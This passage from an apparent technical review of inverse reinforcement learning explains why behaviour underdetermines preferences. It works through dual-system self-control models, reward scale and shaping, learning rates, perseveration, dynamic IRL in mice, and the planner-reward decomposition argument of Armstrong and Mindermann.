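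| Rational, with one reward function | Wrongly infers that the agent likes donuts | Wrongly infers that the agent likes donuts |
| Naive | Infers that only the impulsive system likes donuts | Makes the same kind of error as the rational model |
| Sophisticated | Gets the order of preferences right | Infers that only the impulsive system likes donuts |

The rational model fails because agents that start near the donut eat it, and a single reward function can explain this only if the donut is rewarding. An assistant that relied on this model and had to give the agent either a donut or nothing would give it the donut, although the donut's deliberate reward is −1.

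The correct models succeeded under favorable conditions, with plenty of data and known discount rates, but they were still difficult to fit. Methods that improved a guess step by step ended at poor solutions, so Peysakhovich used differential evolution, a slower method that maintains a population of guesses. The experiment used no human data.

### When behaviour cannot separate the systems

The observer can tell the two rewards apart only because the systems discount the future differently. If both use the same rate γ, V2 + ψV1 is the value of a single reward function, r2 + ψr1, and the sophisticated agent behaves exactly like a rational agent with that reward.

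The same is true of the naive agent. Writing out Q1\* in the formula for r_naive gives

r_naive(s,a) = r2(s,a) + ψ r1(s,a) + γ E[ψV1\*(s′)] − ψV1\*(s)

The last two terms are reward shaping, so they leave the choice probabilities unchanged. In the example with ψ = 5, both versions would behave like a rational agent for whom a donut is worth −1 + 5 = 4 and kale is worth 1. No amount of behaviour would distinguish them from someone who loved donuts and had no inner conflict, or from someone with a deliberate reward of −10 for donuts and a correspondingly stronger impulse.

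With unequal rates, the donut's combined worth changes with its distance in time:

| Steps until the donut | Combined worth if γ1 = 0.6 | Combined worth if γ1 = 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 2.01 | 3.96 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 3.92 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 3.88 |
| 4 | −0.31 | 3.84 |

In the middle column, the person would accept a donut now but refuse one four steps ahead. An observer who knew both rates and the first two values could solve for r2:

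r2 = (2.01 − 4γ1) / (0.99 − γ1)

With the true γ1 of 0.6, this gives −1. An observer who assumed 0.7 would get −2.7, and one who assumed 0.4 would get +0.69 and conclude that the dieter's deliberate system favours donuts. The observer could detect the wrong rate by measuring values at longer delays precisely. Giving the models the true discount rates therefore removed a large part of the problem. The denominator also shows that small errors matter more as the two rates get closer.

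The naive agent is hard to identify even when the rates differ. r_naive then has an additional term, a penalty of ψ(γ2 − γ1)V1\*(s′) for entering a square from which the donut is within reach. With the experiment's parameters, the penalty is 1.95 for a square one move from the donut, 1.17 at two moves and 0.70 at three. This explains the wide detour. It also means that if an observer could assign a reward to every square, a rational agent with an aversion to the squares near the donut would fit the behaviour perfectly. The naive model excludes this explanation because it allows rewards only for the snacks.

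The penalty may also explain why swapping the models gave unequal results. The sophisticated agent walks close to the donut. An observer with the naive model infers from this that the agent feels little temptation, so when the agent eats the donut, the observer has to conclude that the deliberate system likes it. Peysakhovich does not test this explanation.

Finally, ψ and r1 appear only as a product. A donut with an impulsive reward of 1 and ψ = 5 leads to the same behaviour as one with an impulsive reward of 5 and ψ = 1.

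### Systems that take turns

Two systems may be easier to separate if they take turns instead of compromising. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (Masatlioglu and Vu, 2025) presents a model in which the deliberate system controls a choice with a fixed probability and always picks its favourite option. Otherwise, the automatic system picks each option with a probability proportional to its weight. Choices from sets of two and three options are enough to recover the fixed probability, the deliberate system's ranking and the automatic system's weights.

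For example, suppose the deliberate system is in control 20% of the time, and its favourite option has an automatic weight of 0.1 while three other options have weights of 0.3 each. The person picks the favourite 40% of the time from any pair that includes it and 31% from any such trio, less often than any of its rivals. But when all four options are available, they pick the favourite 28% of the time and each of the others 24%. Adding options reduces how often the automatic system picks the favourite, but the deliberate system still contributes 20 percentage points. An observer who ranked the options by how often the person chose them from small sets would put the favourite last.

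Masatlioglu and Vu also fitted the model to human choices between delayed payments, from an experiment in which 88 people compared sums ranging from 7 guilders after one week to 10 guilders after seven weeks. The model fitted better than standard alternatives, with the deliberate system in control 62.5% of the time. But the experiment offered only pairs, so the researchers had to assume the deliberate system's ranking, and they assumed it prefers earlier payment. Under that assumption, the automatic weights were highest for the longest delay, which is the reverse of Peysakhovich's assumption that the impulsive system is the impatient one. The data are also pooled across people, so the two "systems" could partly be two kinds of people.

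Bhardwaj and LiCalzi (2026), in *Choice via Dual Ownership*, study people whose choices follow one of two preferences, depending on the options available. Under one of their rules, the first preference governs every choice between two options, and the second may take over when there are more. Choices then reveal the first preference completely and the second only in part. But exchanging the names of the two preferences never changes a choice, so behaviour can show that a person has two preferences without showing which is the person's own.

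### Which reward should count?

Peysakhovich assumes that the deliberate system's reward is the true one. This gives a clear test of whether an intervention helps, which models where a person's preferences change from moment to moment lack. It also fits how people try to control themselves. Some pay a personal trainer to get them out of bed at 6 a.m., which would make no sense if they endorsed the urge to stay in bed.

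Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, make the same assumption about users of online platforms, though they acknowledge that one could say a person has two sets of preferences. They compare a platform to a host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it, although the guest was hoping the host would take it away. In their model, an item that appeals to the impulsive system makes the user move on to the next item automatically.

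Suppose each item adds 2 to the deliberate system's reward until it has had enough, and the time spent on any item subtracts 1. One user has had enough after 18 items on average and then watches one more on impulse. Another has had enough after 10 and then watches nine more. Both watch 19 items, but the first gains 17 from the visit and the second gains 1. If the platform made its items slightly more compelling, the second user's sessions would get longer until the visits were no longer worthwhile, and then the user would quit. A platform that measured satisfaction by time spent would see improvement until the user quit.

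These examples are a good argument against taking behaviour at face value, but a weaker one for ignoring the impulsive system entirely, since the pleasure of eating a donut is real. We can't infer from behaviour how much weight that pleasure deserves, because a change in the scale of r1 can be offset by a change in ψ. For example, a person would act the same way if the impulsive reward were 1 and ψ were 5 as they would if the impulsive reward were 5 and ψ were 1. Adding the two systems' rewards gives 0 for the donut and 1 for the kale in the first case, but 4 for the donut and 1 for the kale in the second.

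Another difficulty is whether the effort of self-control counts. For the person with ψ = 5, it decides whether some kinds of help are worth giving:

| What the assistant does | Deliberate reward | Deliberate reward minus control cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaves the person to choose the donut | −1 | −1 |
| Pressures them to choose kale with the donut still there | 1 | −4 |
| Takes the donut away before they choose | 1 | 1 |

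An assistant that used only r2 would rate the last two options equally. Fudenberg and Levine treat self-control as causing a real loss to both selves, which supports using the last column.

The deliberate system's goals can also be less admirable than the impulsive system's. Peysakhovich cites research in which cooperation depends on an impulsive system that has learned social habits and a deliberate system that maximises reward. If someone's first impulse is to help a stranger but they then calculate that it isn't worth the trouble, an assistant that served only the deliberate system would help them be less generous.

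### Judging welfare by choice alone

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, the economists Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose a way to judge whether someone is better off without deciding which system's preferences are the real ones. They count x as better than y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. Whenever the person's choices between x and y conflict, their criterion doesn't rank the two.

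The person with ψ = 2.5 can have a donut, kale or nothing, and having nothing is always worth 0 to them. When they choose for today, the donut is worth 1.5 and the kale 1. When they choose for tomorrow, the donut is worth 0.51 and the kale 0.99. The criterion therefore ranks both foods above nothing but does not rank them against each other. An assistant that followed it would give this person a donut if there was no kale, even though the deliberate system's reward for donuts is negative. The ranking also depends on which choices the observer includes. When the person chooses two days ahead, the donut is worth −0.08, so if the observer includes that choice, the criterion no longer ranks the donut above nothing.

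Bernheim and Rangel see reasonable arguments on both sides of such a conflict. A choice made in advance is less vulnerable to lapses of self-control. But people may appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them, and think about it too abstractly from a distance. Asking people which of their choices should count doesn't resolve the conflict, because they have to answer before the moment of temptation, which makes their answer another choice made from a distance. This weakens the argument from personal trainers, since people also hire them in advance.

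The criterion does allow an observer to exclude a choice if there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options. Bernheim and Rangel give the example of American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left, which is not evidence that they want to be hit by a car. Bernheim and Rangel also argue that drug cues disrupt an addicted person's ability to predict rewards, so choices made away from those cues are a better guide to what the person wants. This justifies siding with the deliberate system in some cases, but it requires evidence about how the person made the choice. A dieter who knows what a donut will do to the diet and eats it anyway has not misunderstood the options.

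The criterion would also have to change for IRL, because a Boltzmann-rational person has some chance of choosing any option. The observer would have to decide how rare a choice must be to count as never happening, or first separate the noise from the conflict between the two systems.

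## Parameters that trade off against reward

When two systems discount the future equally, an observer can learn only their combined reward from behaviour, however long they watch. The other human models have similar ambiguities. Even when the observer has picked the right family of model, a change in one quantity can offset a change in another. Some of these offsets are exact, so more behaviour of the same kind never distinguishes the quantities. Others are approximate, and how much they matter depends on how many choices the observer sees and when the person makes them.

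### Scale and shaping

Reward R and inverse temperature β enter the Boltzmann rule only as the product βR, so choices determine rewards only up to scale. An assistant that only has to pick a drink can ignore this, but one with a single cup of coffee left and two people to serve needs to know whether the more consistent chooser cares more about coffee or just makes fewer errors.

A reward of known size sets the scale, as money does in the advertising auctions. The observer then knows what a coffee is worth in dollars to each person, though a dollar may matter more to one than to the other.

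Reward shaping creates a larger gap. Rawat and Rust explain it by counting unknowns. A task with |S| states and |A| actions has |S| × |A| rewards to infer. The probabilities of the actions in each state must add up to 1, so behaviour supplies only |S| × (|A| − 1) independent numbers. The shortfall is one number per state, which is exactly the freedom that shaping uses. In an extreme case, the observer sets the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often the demonstrator takes it. With β = 1 and soft values, this reward fits any behaviour perfectly, but it is only a restatement of the behaviour. (Someone still learning can reveal differences that shaping hides from an observer of a finished policy.)

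Economists often close the gap by assuming they know the reward for one "anchor" action in every state, such as a reward of 0 for doing nothing. Rawat and Rust warn that a wrong anchor gives wrong rewards even though the model still fits perfectly. For example, suppose coffee is worth 1 to someone every day. Going without it is worth 0 at weekends but −1 on workdays, when it gives them a headache. An observer who sets going without at 0 every day will infer that coffee is worth 1 at weekends and 2 on workdays. These rewards predict every choice about coffee correctly, but the observer will wrongly conclude that the person would like to swap a day off for an extra workday.

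Beliefs can also trade off against reward. IRL usually assumes that people's beliefs are true and infers their reward, so it attributes the effects of any false belief to the reward. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players that instead fixed the reward, at 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, and inferred servers' beliefs about their chances from their choices of serve.

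### Fast learning or a large reward

Suppose someone starts with an estimate of zero for a drink and gets the same reward R every time they have it. After n cups, their scaled value for the drink is

βQ = βR (1 − (1 − α)^n)

The table gives the probability that they choose it over an alternative worth 0, for two different learners.

| Cups so far | α = 0.1, βR = 4 | α = 0.2, βR = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
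| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 0.97 | 0.88 |

If β is the same for both, the slower learner likes the drink twice as much. After one cup their choices are identical, because the first step depends only on the product αβR, which is 0.4 for both. After five cups the difference is still small. An observer would typically need about 480 choices made at that stage to favour the right learner by 20 to 1, compared with about 54 made after twenty cups.

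Late choices reveal βR, because learning is nearly complete by then, but almost nothing about α. Early choices reveal the product αβR, so an observer who wants both α and βR needs records from both stages. Letting people practise before recording them therefore helps with estimating the reward, but leaves little information about how they learn.

When the reward varies from cup to cup, the observer can also look at how long each outcome influences choices, since each later trial multiplies its weight by 1 − α. For both learners in the table, a typical reward initially adds 0.40 to the scaled value. One trial later, it contributes 0.36 for the slower learner and 0.32 for the faster one, and two trials later, 0.32 and 0.26. Measuring such small differences takes a lot of data, even when the observer can see every outcome.

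### Optimism or a better option

Unequal learning rates can make an option look more rewarding than it is. Suppose a café's coffee is good half the time, a good cup is worth 1 and a bad cup is worth 0. A customer learns at a rate of 0.3 from good surprises and 0.1 from bad ones. Their estimate V stops rising on average when the expected gains and losses balance:

0.5 × 0.3 × (1 − V) = 0.5 × 0.1 × V

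This gives V = 0.75, although the average cup is worth only 0.5. An observer who assumes equal learning rates and sees how often the cups are good would infer that a good cup is worth 1.5.

This mistake is hard to catch at a café like this one. Suppose the optimistic customer is compared with an ordinary learner who has α = 0.1 and really values a good cup at 1.5. After a bad cup, both lower their estimates by a tenth. After a good cup, the optimist's estimate rises by 0.3 × (1 − V) and the ordinary learner's by 0.1 × (1.5 − V). These increases are equal when V is 0.75. The two learners differ noticeably only when their estimates are far from 0.75, as they are on the first few visits.

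Cafés of different quality would separate them:

| Share of good cups | Optimist's average estimate | Ordinary learner's average estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 80% | 0.92 | 1.20 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.50 |

An observer who has seen only the middling café would therefore overestimate by 50% how much the optimist would gain from a perfect one. Perseveration can also look like unequal learning rates, so an observer who allows for optimism may wrongly infer it in someone who merely repeats their choices.

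### Routine or taste

Economists face the problem of separating repetition from preference in employment data. People who had a job last year are more likely to have one this year. In *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (1981), James Heckman distinguished two explanations. Under state dependence, having a job changes a person's later chances of having one. Under heterogeneity, people differ in lasting ways that the researcher can't see, and past employment predicts later employment only because it reflects those differences. Perseveration is a form of state dependence, and stable tastes that differ between people are a form of heterogeneity.

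Suppose half of a population chooses coffee on 88% of mornings and the other half on 12%, with no perseveration. On average, people repeat the previous day's drink 79% of the time. An observer who treated them as identical would infer that they are indifferent between the drinks and have a perseveration weight φ of 1.3.

The order of choices can reveal this error. Under stable tastes, someone who had coffee and then tea is as likely to have coffee next as someone who had tea and then coffee, 50% in both cases. If people were indifferent between the drinks and tended to repeat only their last choice, the probability of coffee next would be 21% after coffee then tea and 79% after tea then coffee.

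But order doesn't always help. Imagine that everyone starts out indifferent, and that each person's chance of choosing coffee is

(1 + past coffees) / (2 + all past drinks)

Here every choice strengthens a routine, and nobody has a taste for either drink. The probability of coffee, coffee, tea is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and any other order of two coffees and a tea has the same probability. A second population has no routines. Each person's taste gives them a fixed chance of choosing coffee, and these chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The probability of coffee, coffee, tea is again 1/12. Every possible sequence has the same probability in both populations, a known result for a model called Pólya's urn. An observer could therefore watch everyone in both populations forever without learning which population had the tastes.

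Breaking this tie requires something that changes people's past choices without changing their tastes. Ben Handel's *Adverse Selection and Inertia in Health Insurance Markets* (2013) uses a good example. A large American firm introduced new health plans and required all its employees to choose one. In later years, employees who did nothing kept their old plan, even though prices had changed considerably. New employees had no old plan and chose at the current prices, so their choices showed what people with similar tastes would choose if they had no previous plan.

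Handel estimated an average inertia of $2,032. Roughly speaking, another plan had to be better by that much a year before a typical employee would switch. This amount corresponds to φ/β, the perseveration weight converted into units of reward, and it can be stated in dollars because the plans have prices.

The implications of the $2,032 for welfare are much less clear. If it measures the trouble of comparing plans and filling in forms, employees who stayed put were right to do so, and pushing them to switch would put them through that trouble. If they simply didn't notice that prices had changed, switching would have been easy and staying was an expensive mistake. Employees make the same choices in both cases, so the estimate can't show which explanation is right. The best clue is the size of the figure, which suggests inattention because few people would demand $2,000 for an afternoon of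 paperwork, but fear of an unfamiliar plan could also be a real burden. In Handel's simulations, reducing inertia also lowered welfare overall, because better individual choices made it harder for the generous plans to spread the costs of sick members.

### Rewards that change over time

The methods described so far assume that the reward stays fixed while the person changes. Some recent methods instead assume that the demonstrator plans well at every moment and that the reward changes. They come mainly from neuroscience, where researchers want to know what an animal is trying to do when nobody has given it a task.

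Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, describe the reward at time t as a weighted sum of a few maps:

r_t(s) = Σ g_k(t) u_k(s)

Each map u_k assigns a reward to every place s, and the weight g_k(t) sets how much that map counts at time t. A prior keeps the weights from changing quickly, on the assumption that thirst and tiredness build up slowly. At each moment the animal plans as if its current reward will last forever, and chooses by the exponential rule. The observer alternates between improving the maps and the weights. The method has no separate β, so an animal that chooses more consistently gets larger weights.

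Ashwood and colleagues first recovered the true maps and weights of simulated agents, then applied the method to mice in a dark maze with 127 locations. Ten thirsty mice could drink from a water port at one of the dead ends. From 200 of their trips, the method found one map that rewards the water port and another that rewards the way home. The water port was more rewarding at the start of a trip, but home became more rewarding after about six seconds. Ten other mice had as much water as they wanted outside the maze and none inside it. For these mice, the method found a home map and an "explore" map that rewards many places. For both groups, the changing reward predicted held-out trips far better than a fixed one.

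Later methods, such as *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023), replace gradual drift with sudden switches between a few reward functions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea with a model called SWIRL, in which the chance of a switch depends on where the animal is, and each reward function can depend on the last few places it visited. For example, a mouse that is still beside the water port has probably just drunk and is likely to turn to another goal, while one far from the port may be getting thirsty again. SWIRL fitted two sets of animal recordings better than versions without this dependence on history.

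Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, use a small neural network to decide how much of the history matters. Their method, PRISM, assumes a fixed number of "intentions", each with its own reward function. The network reads the record step by step and gives each intention k a weight f_k(t). The observer then calculates how likely it is that intention k was behind the action at time t:

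P(k at t) = f_k(t) π_k(a_t|s_t) / Σ f_j(t) π_j(a_t|s_t)

Here π_k is the Boltzmann policy for intention k. The algorithm uses these probabilities to retrain the network and refit each reward function, giving more weight to actions that probably belong to that function. It then repeats the process.

With three intentions, PRISM's average log-likelihood on held-out recordings of the thirsty mice was −0.65, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL. These values correspond to typical probabilities of 52% and 48% for the mice's actions. The three intentions were seeking water, going home and exploring, the same ones SWIRL had found.

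This comparison may make PRISM look better than it is. In the maze experiment, the network's input at each step includes the action the mouse takes at that step, so it can favour the intention that best explains that action. This might also partly explain why the held-out score keeps improving as intentions are added, from −0.65 with three to −0.52 with six. Sheng and colleagues describe the score as levelling off from four intentions, but they choose three because the maze has only two obvious goals, water and home, which leaves one intention for exploring, and because SWIRL's main results also use three. The fit alone therefore does not establish how many goals a mouse has.

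### What these methods would find in a learner

Suppose a mouse likes water equally all night but has to learn where to find it. An observer who lets the reward change over time can reproduce any learner's one-step choices exactly, by setting the reward at each moment equal to the learner's current estimate. For the slower learner in the earlier table, with α = 0.1 and βR = 4, the inferred reward multiplied by β would be 0.4 after one drink, 1.6 after five and 3.5 after twenty. The observer would wrongly conclude that water had become almost nine times as rewarding.

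In a maze, the methods would misread the learning in different ways. The table gives predictions that follow from their assumptions, not experimental results.

| Method | Likely result for a mouse that is only learning |
| --- | --- |
| Dynamic IRL, with time running through the whole night | A weight on water that grows gradually |
| Dynamic IRL, with time restarting on each trip | Weights that average the early and late trips |
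| SWIRL | Switches from exploring to seeking water, which depend on where the mouse is |
| PRISM | A switch from exploring to seeking water, which can depend on what the mouse has already found |

Ashwood and colleagues measure time from the start of each trip. They also selected similar trips for the analysis, which excluded roughly the first 25 for each mouse. They welcome this exclusion because they were not studying learning. It is a sensible precaution, since a switching model could easily misrepresent a sudden gain in knowledge as a change of goal. In the study that produced the recordings, *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, mice mastered a route with six three-way decisions after only about ten rewards. Their knowledge also improved in sudden steps, each lasting no more than a few minutes.

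Even a mouse that has finished learning could appear to switch goals without any change in what it wants. The port gave water at most once every 90 seconds. A mouse that knew this would leave after drinking and come back later, even if it were still just as thirsty. If the state included the time since the last drink, a single fixed reward could explain the whole trip.

Sheng and colleagues' simulated test has a similar ambiguity. An agent tries to reach a goal, and each barrier it runs into raises a hidden "frustration" counter that makes it more likely to give up. PRISM tracked well when the agent gave up, and it predicted held-out behaviour best. It also estimated the values of an agent that had given up more accurately than its rivals did, though a method with one reward function was more accurate for an agent still heading for the goal. But an agent that still wanted the goal and was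 learning that the way was blocked would also give up after several barriers. The researchers knew that the goal had changed because they had programmed the change.

The third experiment used recordings of people operating a robot arm by remote control. PRISM divided the recordings into approaching an object, gripping it, carrying it and making small adjustments, with a separate reward function for each. These are useful descriptions of what the arm is doing, but the four reward functions need not represent different desires, because someone who moves a cup across a table wants the cup moved throughout.

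Perseveration would mislead these methods too. *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice* describes a task in which turning a wheel one way earns a reward 80% of the time and turning it the other way 20% of the time, until the probabilities swap. The mice's choices depended largely on their previous choices. To an observer who didn't know the reward probabilities, a mouse that made a long run of left turns and then a long run of right turns would look as if it wanted first one and then the other.

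Researchers now use models with changing rewards to study learning itself. Jha, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior*, studied mice learning to follow cues through a labyrinth and inferred how the animals' internal rewards changed as they learned. Their model predicted held-out actions and could generate realistic behaviour. *Inferring learning rules during de novo task learning* instead treats the rewards as known. In its model of 31 mice learning a visual task, the weights that drive the animals' choices change according to a learning rule. Good predictions from a model with changing rewards don't show that a mouse's rewards have changed, because a learner with fixed rewards could produce the same improvement.

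In some methods the conclusion follows directly from the algebra. Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling*, describe behaviour as a changing mixture of reusable patterns, or motifs. They fit weights u(t) that determine the animal's action values, and then convert them into reward weights w(t):

w(t) = u(t) − γ × (a term for the value of later states at time t)

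The formula assumes that the action values at time t are correct for the reward at time t. If the values change because the animal has learned something, the formula treats that as a change in reward.

Outcomes can help to distinguish a changing reward from learning. A reward can change in any way over time, but a learner's estimates have to follow from what has happened to it. Drinking makes a thirsty mouse want water less for a while, but if the mouse is learning, finding water also makes it more likely to return to the same place. An observer could look for the first effect within trips and the second across them. However, a method that lets the reward depend freely on history could still attribute both effects to changes in reward.

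### Checking whether a fit recovers the parameters

Researchers usually check whether ties like these matter in practice with a parameter recovery test. They set the parameters of a simulated learner, generate its choices, fit the model to those choices and compare the fitted parameters with the ones they set.

Zhu and colleagues ran such tests on 1,000 simulated records for each version of the task. Each learner made 200 choices, and the fitting methods were given the payments. In the simplest version, the learner has one learning rate and one sensitivity to reward. In others, each option has its own learning rate and sensitivity. One version adds a tendency to repeat choices, with its own learning rates and sensitivities.

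The table shows typical results for Zhu and colleagues' method, which solves an easier version of the problem and then works out the parameters. The third column converts the errors in the choice probabilities into an equivalent error for a choice between two options, which is easier to picture. The last column gives the error from ignoring the data and guessing 0.5 for every learning rate.

| Simulated task | Learning rates to recover | Choice probabilities as far off as mistaking 50% for | Total error in learning rates | Error from guessing 0.5 |
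| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two options, shared rate | 1 | 54% | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Two options, separate rates | 2 | 58% | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Two options, separate rates and repetition | 4 | 60% | about 0.7 | 0.57 |
| Ten options, separate rates | 10 | 63% | 1.16 | 0.91 |

The method recovers the learning rate well when the model has only one. Once the model includes repetition, the fitted learning rates are worse than guesses, even though the predicted choices are still fairly accurate. Zhu and colleagues conclude that different sets of parameters can probably produce the same behaviour. They are not very worried about this, partly because each parameter's error stays below 1 in their most complex version. But a learning rate has to lie between 0 and 1, so its error could hardly exceed 1 anyway.

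They also point out that most researchers who fit these models want the learner's values, not the parameters. That is a reasonable defence in neuroscience, where the payments are known. It doesn't help in IRL, because the observer has to divide the fitted value into a reward, a sensitivity and a learning rate. The payments were given in these tests, so the results probably understate how hard the problem is when the rewards are unknown.

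### What a prior can add

A Bayesian observer with a prior can always get an answer, but it may contain little besides the prior. Suppose the observer thinks there is an 80% chance that coffee is worth 1.10 more than tea and β is 1, and a 20% chance that it is worth 0.55 more and β is 2. The probability of choosing coffee is the same in both cases, so the odds will still be 80 to 20 after a million mornings.

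In short records, parameter settings that predict nearly the same choices are almost as hard to tell apart as settings that predict exactly the same choices. For the two learners who differed in learning rate and reward size, the first five choices would shift the odds between them by less than 1% on average. From the same choices, an observer who expected a learning rate of 0.1 would infer a reward twice as large as an observer who expected 0.2 would.

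The ten-option test shows how much a prior can contribute to the accuracy of parameter estimates. Each true sensitivity was between 5 and 10, and all the fitting methods were given this range. Guessing 7.5 for every option would give a typical total error of about 4.6. Zhu and colleagues' own method had an error of about 8. A Bayesian method that explored the whole range of plausible parameters had an error of 4.2, only slightly better than the guess. Zhu and colleagues cite reports that Bayesian fits of these models are not very sensitive to the prior. This may well be true of the predicted choices, but it can't be true of parameters that the data barely constrain.

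Rules for choosing among equally good rewards can also imply an unstated prior. Rawat and Rust note that Ng and Russell's widest-margin rule gives the most probable reward under a prior in which most rewards are likely to be close to zero. This prior fits a maze with one piece of cheese better than it fits a person who enjoys many things a little.

An observer can instead keep every reward that fits the behavior and look for conclusions that all of them support. Rawat and Rust cite work showing that some predictions about new situations are the same under every such reward, while others depend on the assumption used to choose one. For example, if a person's β is unknown, the observer can still be sure that the person prefers coffee to tea, but not that they would walk an extra mile for it.

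## Inference when the human model itself is uncertain

Even the conclusion that a frequent coffee drinker prefers coffee to tea depends on assuming that β is positive. Someone with a negative β tends to pick the worse option. Choices depend only on the product of β and the reward, so 75 coffees in 100 mornings fit a person who dislikes coffee and chooses perversely exactly as well as one who likes coffee and chooses sensibly. The choices are no evidence against the first explanation, though nobody would take it seriously. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask where evidence against it could come from.

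### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann call the human model a planner. They give the observer perfect knowledge of the person's policy, meaning what the person would do in every situation, so more watching cannot help. The observer then has to split that policy into a planner and a reward. The argument runs as follows:

1. A planner and a reward together produce a person's behaviour, and the observer sees only the behaviour.
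2. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that behaviour. A planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour will do.
3. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward. To prefer one reward to another, the observer needs a prior over planners.
4. A prior that favours simple explanations does not help, because some absurd pairs of planner and reward are about as simple as any pair can be.
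5. The intended pair, which matches human judgements about what the person wants and where they go wrong, is more complex than the absurd ones.
6. The observer therefore needs assumptions that neither behaviour nor simplicity can supply.

For someone who has coffee every morning, three of the possible pairs are:

| Planner | Reward for coffee | Reward for tea | What an assistant should serve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
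| Picks the best drink | 1 | 0 | Coffee |
| Picks coffee whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | Either |
| Picks the worst drink | −1 | 0 | Tea |

Observing a rational person in enough different environments can remove the ambiguity caused by reward shaping, but not this one, because the observer can extend all three planners to any new environment.

In Bayesian terms, the likelihood of a reward is now a sum over planners p:

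P(behaviour | R) = Σ P(behaviour | R, p) P(p)

Without the prior P(p), this likelihood is undefined. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a theorem about the losses such ignorance can cause. Whatever policy an assistant follows, there is some reward function under which it loses at least half the maximum possible loss. If each drink could be worth anything from −1 to 1, serving the wrong one could lose as much as 2. Choosing by coin toss limits the expected loss to 1, and no other policy has a lower worst case.

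### Why simplicity does not pick the intended pair

Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. One short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", turns a planner-reward pair into the behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. A few short instructions turn the behaviour into each of the absurd pairs, for example by giving a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else. These pairs therefore have close to the minimum complexity. Reversing the signs of both planner and reward takes one more instruction, so every sensible pair has a sign-reversed counterpart of about the same complexity.

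Step 5 is a conjecture that Armstrong and Mindermann support with informal arguments. A sensible pair has to specify the exact size of each bias, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts what someone will pay for chocolate and why it shifts the price of wine less. It must also specify which actions count as mistakes. People from different cultures disagree about this, and even one person's answers can change with the order of the questions. So a sensible pair includes information about whoever judges the mistakes, and the behaviour doesn't contain that information. A standard simplicity prior halves a pair's probability for each extra bit in its description, so 20 extra bits would make the sensible pair about a million times less probable than an absurd one.

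The conjecture could be false. If people do act by applying something like a planner to something like a reward, the shortest program for their behaviour may do the same, and the sensible pair would be about as simple as the absurd ones. But that would only be a tie, and it would include the opposite twin. It is therefore safer to claim that simplicity can't select the sensible pair than to claim that simplicity counts against that pair.

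Both claims depend on the programming language, since someone could design a language that abbreviates the sensible pair to a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable. They also show that penalising slow programs as well as long ones doesn't solve the problem.

### Three explanations of a smoking habit

An observer can easily dismiss a planner that always chooses the worst option, but has to choose among believable explanations of a real person's behavior. Suppose someone smokes on 95% of the occasions when they could, and let β = 1. The table shows how much smoking is currently worth compared with not smoking.

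| Explanation | Current worth of smoking | Other settings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A taste for smoking | 2.94 | No perseveration, planning only (w = 1) |
| Repetition | 0 | φ = 3.27, with a slowly changing choice trace |
| An outdated stored value | −1 | w = 0.4, with a stored value of 5.57 |

In the last row, the smoker has decided that their health matters more than cigarettes, but the stored value comes from years of cigarettes that felt good. Cigarettes still feel good, so experience does not lower the stored value.

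All three explanations predict the same 95%, yet an assistant should buy cigarettes for the first smoker and help the third one quit. A month in hospital without cigarettes might distinguish the simplest versions of these explanations, because a choice trace would fade over the month but a taste may not. But if the patient smoked less afterwards, an observer committed to the first explanation could say that the hospital stay had changed the patient's taste. Step 2 guarantees that an explanation of this kind always exists, so the observer has to decide which ones to allow.

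### Evidence from outside the behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate one source of evidence with a poker game. Alice has a very strong hand, but Bob is playing as if his were even better, and she stays in. She might be trusting the odds and trying to win, or trusting Bob's confidence and trying to flatter him by losing. Her action fits both rewards, even though they are exact opposites.

Suppose Alice is a computer program that an observer can read. If the program calculates her chance of winning from the cards and stays in when the chance is above half, she wants the money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's manner and stays in when the chance is below half, she wants to lose to him. This reasoning works only if the quantity labelled "chance of winning" really represents her chance of winning. Brains have no such labels, and Daw and colleagues found that even the ventral striatum's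 prediction errors mix stored values with planning.

An observer could also ask the smoker what they want. "I want to quit" is strong evidence under ordinary assumptions about honesty and self-knowledge, but saying it is also behaviour, and for any reward the smoker might have, some planner would produce those words. Inferring what the smoker wants therefore requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People must share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about each other's motives, as Gershman and colleagues' participants mostly did about the man who turned the doorknob the wrong way. Agreement makes an assumption usable but doesn't show that it is true, and when people disagree, someone has to choose whose assumptions to use.

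### Rewards known in advance

An observer who knows what someone is trying to achieve in one task can use their behaviour there as evidence about their planner, then assume the same planner in other tasks. For example, if experimenters change the payments and people switch to the options that now pay more, the observer can rule out planners that ignore money or try to lose it.

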